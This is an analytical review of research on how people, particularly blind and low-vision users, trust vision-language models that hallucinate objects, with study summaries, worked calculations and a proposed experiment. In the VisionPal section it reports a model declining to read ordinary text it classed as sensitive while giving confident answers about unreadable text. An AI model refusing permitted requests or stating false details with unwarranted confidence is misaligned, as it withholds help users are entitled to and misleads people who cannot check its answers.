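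The bets measure trust in the AI only indirectly, though, because players were betting on their own judgement and could bet 10 cents that the AI was wrong. A low bet therefore shows that a player was unsure when to believe the AI. Bets also fell, though by less, in another group where the AI gave five right answers with low confidence, even though it had just been more accurate than usual. So part of the fall was probably due to lost trust in the confidence scores, which VLMs don't usually give.

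The loss of trust also spread to other kinds of question. In a version of the game with trivia and maths, confident errors on one type lowered bets by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other. If VLMs have the same effect, a user who notices that one has reported a fork that isn't in the image may also become warier of its answers about a receipt.

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) studied how a single error affects user trust. Its 364 participants watched an AI classify 14 images while playing either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. In most conditions, the AI flagged one harmless image as dangerous, an error that resembles an object hallucination. The mistake was either minor or severe, and it came first, last or at a random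 point. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5.

Average trust was 3.03 when mistakes were severe and 3.27 when they were minor. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last. In the military role, a severe final mistake lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no mistakes at all, while a minor final mistake made almost no difference. As one participant put it, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." In the social media role, a severe final mistake lowered trust by 0.55 points, which was not statistically significant. With only about 23 people in each combination of conditions, the lack of significance is weak evidence that people in that role cared less.

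The result on timing may be weak evidence about lasting trust, because participants gave their ratings after the last image, when a final mistake was fresh in their minds and no correct answers had followed it. The result on severity seems more likely to apply to VLMs. An invented tumour would probably reduce trust in a model much more than an invented fork would.

### Whether trust comes back

In the betting game, players' bets hardly recovered after they saw five confident errors. The bets averaged 5.4 cents up to question 40 and 5.3 cents after it, although the players were getting better at judging the answers. This caution cost them money. Gains and losses were equal, so a player who was right 90% of the time would earn the most by always betting the full 10 cents. Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the effect on trust as long-term, but the average session lasted 6.7 minutes, and they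 acknowledge that longer gaps between uses might dampen the effect.

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, found that people's stated trust and their behaviour can recover differently. Their 131 participants sorted images into two categories, first alone and then, in a second session, with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Some sorted geometric shapes, and others tried to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45%, and then returned to 90%. Participants rated their trust five times along the way.

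Trust changed little when the accuracy of the advice fell to 75%. Trust had fallen by the time accuracy reached 45%, and it did not recover when the advice improved. The paper's abstract reports a rise instead of this fall, but its discussion and conclusion both describe a fall, so the result needs some caution.

The participants' performance did recover. Peters and Scharlau measured how well people could tell the two categories apart, on a scale where 0 is guessing. The average was 0.95 without advice. With advice, it was about 2.0 at first, 1.3 to 1.4 while the advice was poor, and 2.0 again afterwards. Participants must have kept using the advice, even though they said they trusted it less.

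Players in the betting game could protect themselves by betting less, which may explain the difference. Peters and Scharlau's participants had to classify every image and were much worse at it alone. This fits Lee and See's point that people may use a system they distrust because the alternative is worse. A sighted person who catches a VLM inventing a fork can look at the table instead, so their reliance might fall along with their trust. Someone who needs a sign translated may have no better option than to ask again.

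### What chatbot users report

The experiments deliberately exposed people to errors. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) instead asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their everyday use of text chatbots such as ChatGPT. Among the 187 who used them, 49% said hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% reported a significant loss.

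People could report unchanged trust without having noticed a hallucination and forgiven it. Some respondents had been sceptical from the start, while 18% said they had never experienced a hallucination and 14% weren't sure. Overall, 51% of users reported losing some trust. Among the 68% who had knowingly met a hallucination, the share who did could be as low as 28%, if everyone in the other two groups lost trust, or as high as 75%, if no one in them did.

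The second case is unlikely, though some respondents do seem to have lost trust only when the survey showed them an example of a hallucination. The survey may also have missed the people who lost the most trust, because anyone who had given up chatbots would not have answered these questions.

Those who did lose trust often kept using chatbots. One respondent wrote, "It made me a bit suspicious, but I still don't use ChatGPT any less." Others went back to search engines for information or became more careful. Overall, 38% of respondents said they always checked a chatbot's output and 51% said they sometimes did. They may have overstated how much they check, since some who claimed to check everything also admitted to accepting summaries uncritically.

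### Evidence from vision-language models

How far these results apply to VLMs is uncertain. A classifier gives one label, which is right or wrong, but a description of a photograph might contain ten true claims and one false one, such as a mention of a fork that isn't there. A user may overlook the error, or forgive it because the rest is accurate. But a user who can see the photograph can check the description against it, a check that a text chatbot's user lacks, so a VLM that describes things that obviously aren't there might lose trust faster.

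Direct evidence is scarce. In December 2024, Chiatti and colleagues held a workshop in Berlin with eight people from software and design who had little experience with VLMs. Working in pairs, they asked Video-LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model, about short videos of everyday activities. It answered only 25% of the simplest questions correctly and often described objects that weren't in the video. The participants came to distrust it and suggested removing it from the exercise.

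This is what the view predicts, but hallucination was only one of the model's faults. It also contradicted itself, got stuck repeating a sentence and described the video without answering the question. The participants could also compare its answers with the correct ones, which users normally can't do. They found GPT-4o, which worked from a written description of each video, more believable even when it was wrong.

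*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 56 people, mostly computer science students. Each participant watched seven videos, answered a question about each one and then saw an answer that supposedly came from an AI. One group saw answers with deliberate errors. After each answer, participants rated their trust from 0 to 4 and said whether, on a similar task, they would reject the AI's help, use it but check the result, or hand over the task completely. The odds of choosing an option that gave the AI more control were about a sixth as high in the group that saw deliberate errors as in the other groups (odds ratio 0.17, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.63).

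The estimated effect is large but uncertain. Only 13 people were in the group with deliberate errors. Ten of them also saw the answer laid out as a graph, which the same analysis linked to an 81-fold increase in the odds, so the estimate depends heavily on how well the analysis separated the effect of the errors from that of the graph. The questions were about the order of events, so the errors may not have involved invented objects.

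The analysis also compared people with the same stated trust, so it leaves out any effect the errors had by lowering trust and can't show whether they lowered it. If the estimate is roughly right, seeing errors made people more cautious than their trust ratings alone would suggest, and studies that rely on such ratings could miss part of the errors' effect.

Even when participants gave the AI the highest trust rating, they usually did not want to hand over control. In 37 of 64 such cases, they would still have checked its work. They also became more willing to delegate as the session went on, even at the same level of trust. These were intentions about a future task, and participants might act differently in practice.

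A more direct test would give people the same image descriptions with and without an invented object, and vary how easy the object is to check. It would record their trust and whether they act on later descriptions. Until someone runs such a test, the best guess is that users lose trust in a VLM when they notice a serious error, and lose much less when they don't. In a diary study of blind and low-vision people, for instance, *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) reports high trust in an app based on GPT-4o, although the app's accuracy varied considerably.

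## The view that users trust hallucinations they cannot detect

If users lose trust only over the errors they notice, the main danger is that they will keep acting on false descriptions that seem plausible. The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) gives the example of a caption that describes "a group of people smiling at a party" when the picture is a stock image of three people in suits at a funeral. Someone who can't see the picture has no reason to doubt the caption.

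Let e be the share of a model's answers that are false, and c the share of those errors that the user catches. The error rate the user knows about is then:

known error rate = e × c

If 20% of a model's answers are false and the user catches a quarter of them, the user sees an error rate of 5%. The user may then trust the model as if it were right 95% of the time, when it is right 80% of the time. A model that made half as many errors, all obvious enough for the user to catch, would seem to be wrong twice as often. The formula leaves out false alarms, where a user rejects a correct answer, but it shows how trust can depend only on the errors that users notice.

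Blind and low-vision people face this problem more than most, because they often use VLMs for images they can't check themselves.

### Trust and accuracy in everyday use

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* studied 20 blind and low-vision people who used an app called VisionPal for two weeks in late 2024. All of them had experience with such tools. They took a photograph, GPT-4o described it in one sentence, and they could then ask questions about it. After each use, the app prompted them to rate their satisfaction and their trust in the information from 1 to 5.

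The researchers found nothing false in 92% of the one-sentence descriptions. The answers to follow-up questions were much worse, especially when participants wanted the app to read text or graphics. These are the results for questions that the photograph could answer:

| Response | All questions (549) | Text and graphics (156) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, or correct but incomplete | 63.0% | 41.0% |
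| Contained false information | 22.2% | 34.6% |
| Declined to answer | 10.8% | 17.9% |
| Ignored the question or failed to respond | 4.0% | 6.4% |

When the model did answer, 26% of all its answers and 46% of its answers about text contained something false. Many of these errors were small, such as a wrong cooking time or a medicine dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg. The model also declined to answer at the wrong times. When it refused to read text, it was usually because it classified the content as sensitive, but it still gave confident-sounding answers when the text was unreadable.

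Participants rated 446 of their 551 uses of the app. Trust averaged 3.76 and satisfaction 4.13. Only 26 trust ratings (6%) were below the midpoint, typically when a participant had quickly found the answer was wrong by acting on it or asking a sighted person. One participant asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould on it. The app's answer was no, but a friend nearby could see some.

Most of the information was right, so an average rating of 3.76 is not by itself a sign of misplaced trust. The small number of low ratings is stronger evidence. If false answers were as common in the rated uses as in the unrated ones, about 99 of them came up in rated uses, nearly four times the number of low ratings. This comparison is rough, because some conversations may have contained several false answers. Comparing the ratings of conversations with and without a false answer would be a better test,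 but the paper doesn't do this. The researchers had also told participants not to make critical decisions based on the app alone, so a rating of 4 may not mean that someone would have taken the medicine.

Trust was higher when accuracy was much higher. In the same team's earlier diary study of an older captioning system, descriptions scored about 2 out of 3 for accuracy, compared with 2.9 for VisionPal. Average trust was 2.43 on a four-point scale, on which VisionPal's rating would be about 3.07. Other differences between the studies may explain some of the gap. Users still seem able to tell a poor system from a much better one, but noticing one wrong digit in a dosage is much harder.

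Fluent writing may make hallucinations even harder to detect. *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which 20 blind and low-vision people scored AI answers to questions about photographs. Participants tended to find long answers plausible whether or not the answers were correct.

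### Photographs with flaws the user cannot see

Blind users also have to take the photograph without seeing whether it is good. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who regularly used AI to describe images. Two thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photograph was the hardest part. When a tool told them a photograph wasn't good enough, they were on average only slightly to somewhat confident that they knew why.

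Garg and colleagues tested four VLMs on 1,859 photographs that blind people had taken of household products. Sighted people could identify the product in every photograph. The researchers counted a caption as correct only if it gave the product, brand and variety without a serious error.

| Model | Clear photographs | One flaw | Several flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 82.8% | 69.4% |
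| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 78.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 55.7% | 36.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 48.3% | 27.8% |

The flaws were mainly blur, poor framing and rotation. Blur alone reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy to 78.3%, poor framing to 83.6% and rotation to 89.1%. Such flaws are common. In the larger collection that Garg and colleagues drew on, 5,432 recognisable photographs containing text had a flaw that at least four of five annotators agreed on, while 2,599 were clear by a similar standard.

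These figures count a caption that left out the brand as wrong, so they are not hallucination rates. The prompt asked for details such as the brand and discouraged vague language, which may have led the models to guess. All four models are more than a year old. But whatever the exact rates, the difference between clear and flawed photographs is a problem for trust. A user who has learned from clear photographs that GPT-4.1 is almost always right will trust it too much when the label is blurred, and its captions may sound just as confident.

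The survey suggests that users know about some of these errors. On average, participants reported that captions lacking critical information were the most common kind of error they met, and completely made-up captions the least common. However, the survey could include only errors that participants noticed. A caption that labels a pair of boots as food is easy to reject, but one that labels garlic powder as turmeric is less obviously wrong. One participant's tool identified canned pears as canned peaches, to which her husband was severely allergic. Another participant, who had received wrong medicine names, became suspicious when a prescription was taking too long to finish, and called the pharmacy.

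### What checking costs and what it misses

Blind users have developed many ways to check AI descriptions. In *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) studied the practices of 26 blind people, and several later studies describe similar habits. Every method takes effort and misses some errors.

A common way to check a caption is to take more photographs. One of the six people interviewed for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* takes three or four from different angles and believes the answer "bottle" if it comes up three times. If each photograph had an independent 25% chance of a wrong caption, roughly GPT-4.1's error rate on flawed photographs, three in a row would all be wrong only 1.6% of the time (0.25³). But the errors aren't independent, because the same hand may cover the label each time or the same dim kitchen may blur every picture. Garg and colleagues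 cite an experiment in which blind participants caught only half of an object recogniser's errors on food items, even with repeated attempts. Retaking photographs also takes time. In Garg and colleagues' own survey, most participants needed two or three photographs, and nearly half said it usually took two to four minutes to get the information they wanted.

Asking a second model helps when the models make different mistakes. GPT-4.1 correctly identified a blurred can of kidney beans, but Gemini described it as strawberries, Llama as tomato soup and Molmo as turkey chilli. Anyone comparing those answers would know that something was wrong, though not which answer to believe. But when a badly framed photograph showed a blue box of Sprite Zero with the brand name cut off, Gemini, Llama and Molmo all identified it as Pepsi, and GPT-4.1 as Dr Pepper. Models trained on similar data may guess the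 same familiar product when a detail is missing, and their agreement makes the error more convincing. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, explore showing users such variations together.

Questioning the same model again is quicker. One person in the *Explainable AI* interviews liked being able to ask, "Are you sure that's a red shirt?" and hear that it was actually maroon. The new answer may be more accurate, or the model may have changed it only because the user expressed doubt, and someone who can't see the shirt can't tell which. In the VisionPal study, the app gave fully correct answers to 68% of questions that asked it to confirm something.

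Users can check a VLM's description against touch, smell, memory and barcodes. For *Beyond Visual Perception*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 users of Be My AI, an image description tool built on GPT-4. Four had encountered invented details. One was told about an object behind her, looked for it and found nothing, then asked someone, who confirmed that it wasn't there. Another knew her home well enough to tell that the objects the tool described beside her dogs weren't there. But memory is less useful in an unfamiliar hotel room, and touch can't distinguish a can of pears from a can of peaches. A barcode can, if the user finds it, but it doesn't show whether the food has gone off.

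The other ten people in Xie and colleagues' study may have encountered no invented details, or may have missed the ones they encountered. Interviews can't show which happened, so they are a poor way to measure how often checking fails.

A sighted person is usually the best check. More than half of Garg and colleagues' participants would mainly ask a person when safety mattered most, but a similar share would mainly use AI when privacy mattered most. Some didn't want to discuss personal matters with a stranger. More than half said they rarely or never checked product captions with a sighted person.

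Most of these checks also depend on the user already having some doubt. Few people would call a volunteer about an answer that sounds right, and a run of correct answers makes doubt less likely. One VisionPal participant gradually stopped cross-checking after repeated accurate descriptions. This was reasonable given what she had seen, but it left her more exposed to a rare error.

### "Is this safe to eat?"

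Food safety shows how a model can earn trust while making dangerous mistakes. Hansen, Setia and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Language Model-based Food Safety Support*, showed four VLMs 120 images of fresh or rotten food and asked, "Is this safe to eat?" They defined a false positive as rotten food that the model called safe. The reported percentages imply that there were 60 rotten items and give the following counts:

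| Model | Correct | Rotten food called safe | Fresh food called unsafe | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisPercep | 105 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-4 Vision | 101 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 101 | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 56 | 16 | 4 | 44 |

ChatGPT and Gemini had the same accuracy, but Gemini made 12 times as many dangerous errors. VisPercep had the highest accuracy and always gave a definite answer, yet it called more than a fifth of the rotten food safe. ChatGPT made fewer dangerous errors than Gemini but gave no clear answer on 17 images, which count as failures in the accuracy score.

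A second test used 352 time-lapse images of 16 kinds of food spoiling and compared the models' answers with the majority view of five people. Gemini was the most accurate, at 81%, and labelled 20 spoiled items safe. ChatGPT and VisPercep were both 71% accurate, but ChatGPT made 14 such errors and VisPercep made 96. LLaVA made 127.

A user could rely on VisPercep for a long time without noticing this weakness. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 items in someone's kitchen are rotten. At the error rates from the first test, VisPercep would label as safe about 918 fresh items and 11 rotten ones. Its "safe" answers would be right almost 99% of the time, but it would miss more than a fifth of the rotten food. Even a model that always answered "safe" would be right 95% of the time.

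Users would recognise some of the 11 rotten items by smell or texture, and all four models are now old. Overlooking mould is also closer to an omission than to inventing an object, though the model still makes a claim that the image contradicts. But even with a better model, users would learn little from everyday experience about how well it detects a danger that is rare.

### Sighted people who read only the output

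The same argument applies to sighted people when they read a description without looking at the image. An insurance clerk might work from summaries of damage photographs, or a doctor might sign a report that a VLM drafted from a scan. The argument is weaker for the doctor than for a blind user because the doctor can check the scan, but this helps only if the doctor does check it.

Suppose a model drafts 1,000 reports and 50 contain an invented finding. If doctors open 80% of the scans and spot 90% of the invented findings in those, they catch 72% of the errors and miss 14. Suppose a better model invents findings in only 20 reports, and doctors respond by opening just half of the scans. They then catch 45% of the errors and miss 11. The model makes 60% fewer errors, but doctors miss only about a fifth fewer. These figures are illustrative. A hospital could prevent the drop in checking by requiring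 doctors to read every scan before they see the draft.

Doctors may also wait a long time to learn that a report was wrong. In Jones and colleagues' chatbot experiments, a record of wrong answers reduced the chatbot's influence only when people learned the correct answers. A biopsy might eventually show that a reported tumour does not exist, but if a report wrongly says that a scan is normal, doctors might never order the test that would reveal the error. A report based on a mirage could also look like any other draft, and medical mirages tend to describe disease.

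### Sceptical users

One reply, supported by good evidence, is that blind users already know these tools make mistakes and use them because the alternative is worse. In the *Explainable AI* interviews, one participant said she would double-check a medicine but didn't care whether a can of soda was Coke or Pepsi. Several of Garg and colleagues' participants had become cautious about using AI where an error could be life-threatening. An inaccurate answer can also be useful. One VisionPal participant asked about the buttons above his plane seat, and the wrong answer still helped him begin to make sense of them.

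*Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017) found that six blind and visually impaired people trusted automatic captions a lot. When a caption didn't fit its context, they filled in details to explain the mismatch. That study predates VLMs, but *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites more recent research in which blind users sometimes treated AI as more authoritative than it is. In Garg and colleagues' survey, 39 of the 86 participants would rely mostly or almost always on AI alone to read a medication label. AI isn't always their only source of descriptions, since half of the participants used remote sighted assistance at least weekly to identify products.

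Even a sceptical user needs to know when to be sceptical. Let p be the chance that a caption is right, g the gain from acting on a right caption and l the loss from acting on a wrong one, both compared with having no caption. Acting on the caption is worthwhile on average if:

p × g > (1 − p) × l, or l/g < p/(1 − p)

For GPT-4.1 on clear product photographs, p was 98.5%, so acting on an answer is worthwhile if the harm from an error is less than about 66 times the benefit of a right answer. On flawed photographs, p was 74.9% and the limit falls to about 3. Misidentifying the soda is probably below both limits, and misidentifying a can of fruit for someone with a severe allergy is above both. For many cases in between, such as reading the cooking time on a frozen meal, the right choice depends on whether the photograph is clear, which a blind user often can't tell.

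## What makes users' trust follow a model's accuracy

Users gain more from learning to tell a VLM's right answers from its wrong ones than from being reassured or warned about hallucinations. Reassurance meant to restore trust, or warnings meant to reduce excessive trust, could shift trust in right and wrong answers by the same amount.

### The reliance gap

One way to measure this ability is to compare how often a user relies on right and wrong answers:

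reliance gap = share of right answers relied on − share of wrong answers relied on

The gap is 100 points for a perfect judge and zero for someone who accepts every answer, rejects every answer or tosses a coin.

Suppose a VLM answers 100 questions about photographs, 80 of them correctly. Its developer then adds a warning that makes users more suspicious of everything:

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
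|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72 of 80 (90%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 14 of 20 (70%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| All answers accepted | 86% | 66% |
| Reliance gap | 20 points | 20 points |

With the warning, users reject 16 more right answers and four more wrong ones, but they still act on half of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right rises only from 84% to 85%. The warning is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right answer does good. If acceptance of wrong answers had fallen to 50% while acceptance of right ones stayed at 90%, users would have avoided the same four errors without rejecting any more right answers.

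### Warnings and lessons about a model's limits

Real warnings can work better than the one in this example. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 people to rate the accuracy of 18 chatbot answers from 1 to 5. Six answers were genuine, six contained a subtle fabrication (for example, that the sun looks pale violet from space) and six contained an obvious one (that it looks neon green). For about half of the participants, each answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

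| Answers | Rating without warning | Rating with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Glaring fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered belief in the fabrications and left belief in genuine answers unchanged, so people became better at telling them apart. But the effect was small, and people who saw the warning still rated the subtle fabrications above the midpoint of the scale. They also "liked" and shared answers about as often as before. Research on misinformation has had mixed results, and Nahar and colleagues cite one study in which warnings reduced trust in authentic news.

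The warning was the same for every answer, so people could not use it to identify the false ones. Presumably it prompted them to use what they already knew about the sun. Someone who can't see a photograph has less knowledge to draw on, so the same warning might lower their belief in both true and invented details.

Teaching users about a model's specific weaknesses might help more. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, with 418 people in the UK and an AI that classified photographs of skin lesions. One group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction. The other four groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones, both or neither. Everyone then rated 15 predictions, each shown with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heatmap.

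The lesson had small, inconsistent effects, which appeared mostly in comparison with the group that saw no examples. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the particular cases people saw mattered more than what they learned beforehand. They measured calibration as the distance between a person's trust and the AI's actual performance on those cases. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in calibration, while the lesson and examples explained about 3%.

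That comparison probably exaggerates how much people learned from the cases. The AI was more accurate on some sets than on others, so the gap between trust and accuracy would vary even if everyone always gave the average trust rating of 70 out of 100. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the lesson and examples explained a further 5.4%. Participants also never saw the true diagnoses, so they had little chance to learn which predictions deserved trust.

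### Confidence scores

A confidence score could help users decide which answers to doubt if it is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Calibration alone doesn't ensure this. An AI that is right 70% of the time and shows "70%" beside every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

Li and colleagues tested what happens when an AI's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In two experiments with 126 people each, participants guessed whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw a scripted AI's suggestion and confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in every condition, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%. In the second experiment, the researchers also told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback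 during ten practice tasks.

| Average confidence shown | Misuse | Disuse | Accuracy gained from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |
| 80%, with disclosure and feedback | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 points |

Without help, only 26% of the people who used the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident. Disclosure and feedback raised this to 74% and reduced misuse, but people also rejected more of the AI's good advice. The resulting change in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.62). People lost trust in the AI's predictions as well as its confidence scores, even though the predictions were as accurate as before. Much as in the example of the unhelpful warning, trust fell but decisions improved little.

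Scores that better reflect whether an answer is right can widen the gap. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, had people judge a VLM's answers without seeing the images. Participants saw the question, the answer and the model's explanation, and some also saw a score for the explanation. The score multiplied two numbers:

score = visual fidelity × contrastiveness

GPT-4o turned the explanation's claims about the image into yes/no questions and checked them against the picture. Visual fidelity is the share of claims it confirmed. Contrastiveness is how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with the alternatives. In one example, the model wrongly said that a photograph showed noon, citing the shadows and a clock on a building but not the time on the clock. The explanation's fidelity was 0.50 and its contrastiveness 0.57, giving a combined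 score of only 0.29.

On general questions about photographs, showing this score raised participants' accuracy by 11.1 points. They believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often and rejected right answers 5.3 points less often. If these are shares of the wrong and right answers respectively, as the gain in accuracy suggests, the gap between belief in right and wrong answers widened by about 21 points. The scores helped more than random numbers shown in the same way, so participants were not just responding to the presence of a score. Better-calibrated scores led to better judgements, but changing the score's label made little difference.

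This is the best evidence here that a display can reduce both kinds of mistake, but the participants were not blind users making decisions in their own lives, and the analysis left out answers they marked "unsure". The scores were also less reliable on photographs taken by blind people. On questions about those photographs, GPT-4o's wrong answers scored slightly higher on average than its correct ones. He and colleagues attribute this mainly to strict answer labels that marked valid answers as wrong.

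Another approach is to direct users to evidence they can check. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports two experiments in which citations to the underlying analysis made correct claims about data seem more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate. A VLM could highlight the part of a photograph where it claims to see a fork, though this would help only people who can see the photograph. Users may also check more often when a model expresses doubt in words. In a pilot by Sohn, Hong and Park (*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*), people opened a chatbot's source 70% of the time when its answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the time otherwise, but the pilot had only six participants.

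### Showing where descriptions disagree

Blind users already compare apps by hand, and Chen and colleagues built a tool that does it for them. It collects three descriptions of an image from each of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and summarises where they agree and disagree. Fifteen blind and low-vision people tested it with nine images chosen to be difficult or ambiguous, including blurred photographs, charts and images that raised questions of taste. They had four minutes per image to name any unreliable claims. They were given a single description for three of the images, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the tool's summary with a combined description for the other three.

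| | One description | List of nine | Summary and combined description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability rating, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |
| False or unverifiable claims flagged | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Claims flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |

With the summary, participants trusted the descriptions less and flagged about five times as many bad claims as with a single description. Their flags were also more often right, at 88% compared with 78%, leaving aside matters of opinion. With a single description, people often relied on tone. One participant judged the description of a chart very reliable because it contained no "perhaps" or "there may be", although the chart was among the images whose descriptions had the most factual errors.

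The fivefold increase overstates the benefit, because nine descriptions contain more errors to find than one. The counts also don't show what share of the errors participants caught. Every image was hard, so the study can't show whether trust would stay high when the models correctly described a clear photograph. If the tool also lowered trust in good descriptions, some of its benefit would disappear.

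Disagreement between descriptions is an imperfect sign of error. In the two conditions with several descriptions, participants made nearly all their flags because of inconsistencies, and they were often suspicious of details that only one or two descriptions mentioned. One person flagged a correct figure for Romania on a map because some models had left it out. A list of nine descriptions is also tiring to hear through a screen reader, and 13 of the 15 participants said it contained too much information.

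### When models agree on the same invented object

Comparing models cannot reveal an error that they all make. Models with similar language priors may all report the same nonexistent fork, much as three models misidentified the same box of Sprite Zero as Pepsi.

To see how much this matters, suppose that one photograph in ten is a table setting where each of three models has an 80% chance of inventing a fork. On other photographs, each has a 5% chance. Each model then invents a fork in 12.5% of photographs overall. If their errors were unrelated, all three would invent one in only 0.2% of photographs (0.125³). But because their errors cluster in the same scenes, the figure is:

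0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ = 5.1%

This is about 26 times as often, and in each case the tool would tell the user that all the models agree.

Real models do share errors. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) compared 17 VLMs from eight families on three sets of questions about images and found that they behaved like only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, the majority was wrong even though the best model was right. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three independently trained VLMs confidently gave the same wrong answer while ignoring the relevant part of the image. These examples were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how common such cases are.

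Recent models can still repeat their errors when asked again. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, asked models to click on a described item in a screenshot. When GPT-6.1 clicked in the wrong place, asking it again revealed a disagreement only 17% of the time. Asking a different model revealed one 61% of the time, but also raised more false alarms. In the other 39% of errors, the second model clicked on nearly the same wrong spot. A misplaced click is not a hallucination, but the result shows why it is worth asking a second model, and why agreement between the two does not prove the answer is correct.

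A majority vote can also discard a correct minority answer. In the same study, a vote among three models missed 12.3% of targets. When another step scored and compared the same candidate clicks, the miss rate fell to 9.3%. A display should therefore show users the minority answers too, though the Romania example suggests that users may distrust them.

The automatic checks in *Believing without Seeing* have a similar weakness. If the model that checks an explanation is also biased towards reporting a fork on a laid table, it may confirm a fork that isn't there and raise the score of a false answer.

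### What users learn from experience

People use the same VLM for many tasks, and its accuracy on one may be a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied how people's beliefs about an AI carry over between tasks. Their 240 participants did ten trials of each of three tasks with a scripted AI, in random order. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. In each trial, participants chose whether to let the AI answer, learned the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

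For every ten percentage points higher that participants rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they rated it about three points higher at the start of the next. Some of this link could exist because some people are generally more optimistic about AI. But the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted starting beliefs when the analysis left out participants' final estimates, and optimism can't easily explain that because the order was random.

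Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of trust from one task to another as irrational. This seems too strict, because performance on one task can be some evidence about the quality of the whole system. But users may give that evidence too much weight. For example, someone impressed by a VLM's prose might at first trust its reading of a blurred label too much.

Within each task, participants changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose someone thinks the AI is 60% accurate and holds that belief as firmly as if they had seen nine answers. One correct answer should raise their estimate by (100 − 60)/(9 + 1) = 4 points, but a typical participant would raise it by about two. These participants received immediate feedback, whereas many users of image descriptions get little or none and would probably learn even more slowly. Even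 if they learned the AI's average accuracy, they would not know which answers were wrong.

People's beliefs about the AI and themselves do affect how much they rely on it. Participants in the same study were more likely to let the AI answer when they thought it was accurate, and less likely when they were confident in themselves. Chiatti and colleagues also found that trust predicted delegation in the 392 trials of their video experiment. When a person's trust was one point higher than their usual level on a five-point scale, the odds that they would choose to give the AI more control were about 15 times as high. For someone with a 5% chance of handing over a similar task completely, this would raise the chance to about 44%.

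People who trusted the AI usually still wanted to check its work. Showing answers as a graph was linked to greater willingness to delegate, but it did not reliably make that willingness match people's trust. Chiatti and colleagues' experiment recorded only intentions, so they propose that future studies record what people actually hand over, what they check and when they take back control.

### A study that could settle the question

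A decisive study would measure the reliance gap in people who can't see the image or have no time to look. Researchers could photograph the same table with and without a fork and give both photographs the same fluent description, which mentions a fork. The description would be false for one photograph, but its wording could not reveal the error. Randomly assigned groups would receive the plain description, a general warning, a confidence score or a summary of disagreements between models. Another group would see random scores, to separate the effect of the information in a score from the effect of seeing any score.

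Participants would have to act on the descriptions, with something to gain or lose, and could spend a little time checking them. The study would record acceptance of true and false descriptions separately, along with participants' checks and stated trust. It should include clear and flawed photographs, and several models should make the same errors as often as they do in ordinary use. Only some participants would learn after each decision whether the description was true, but all would return weeks later to do a different visual task.

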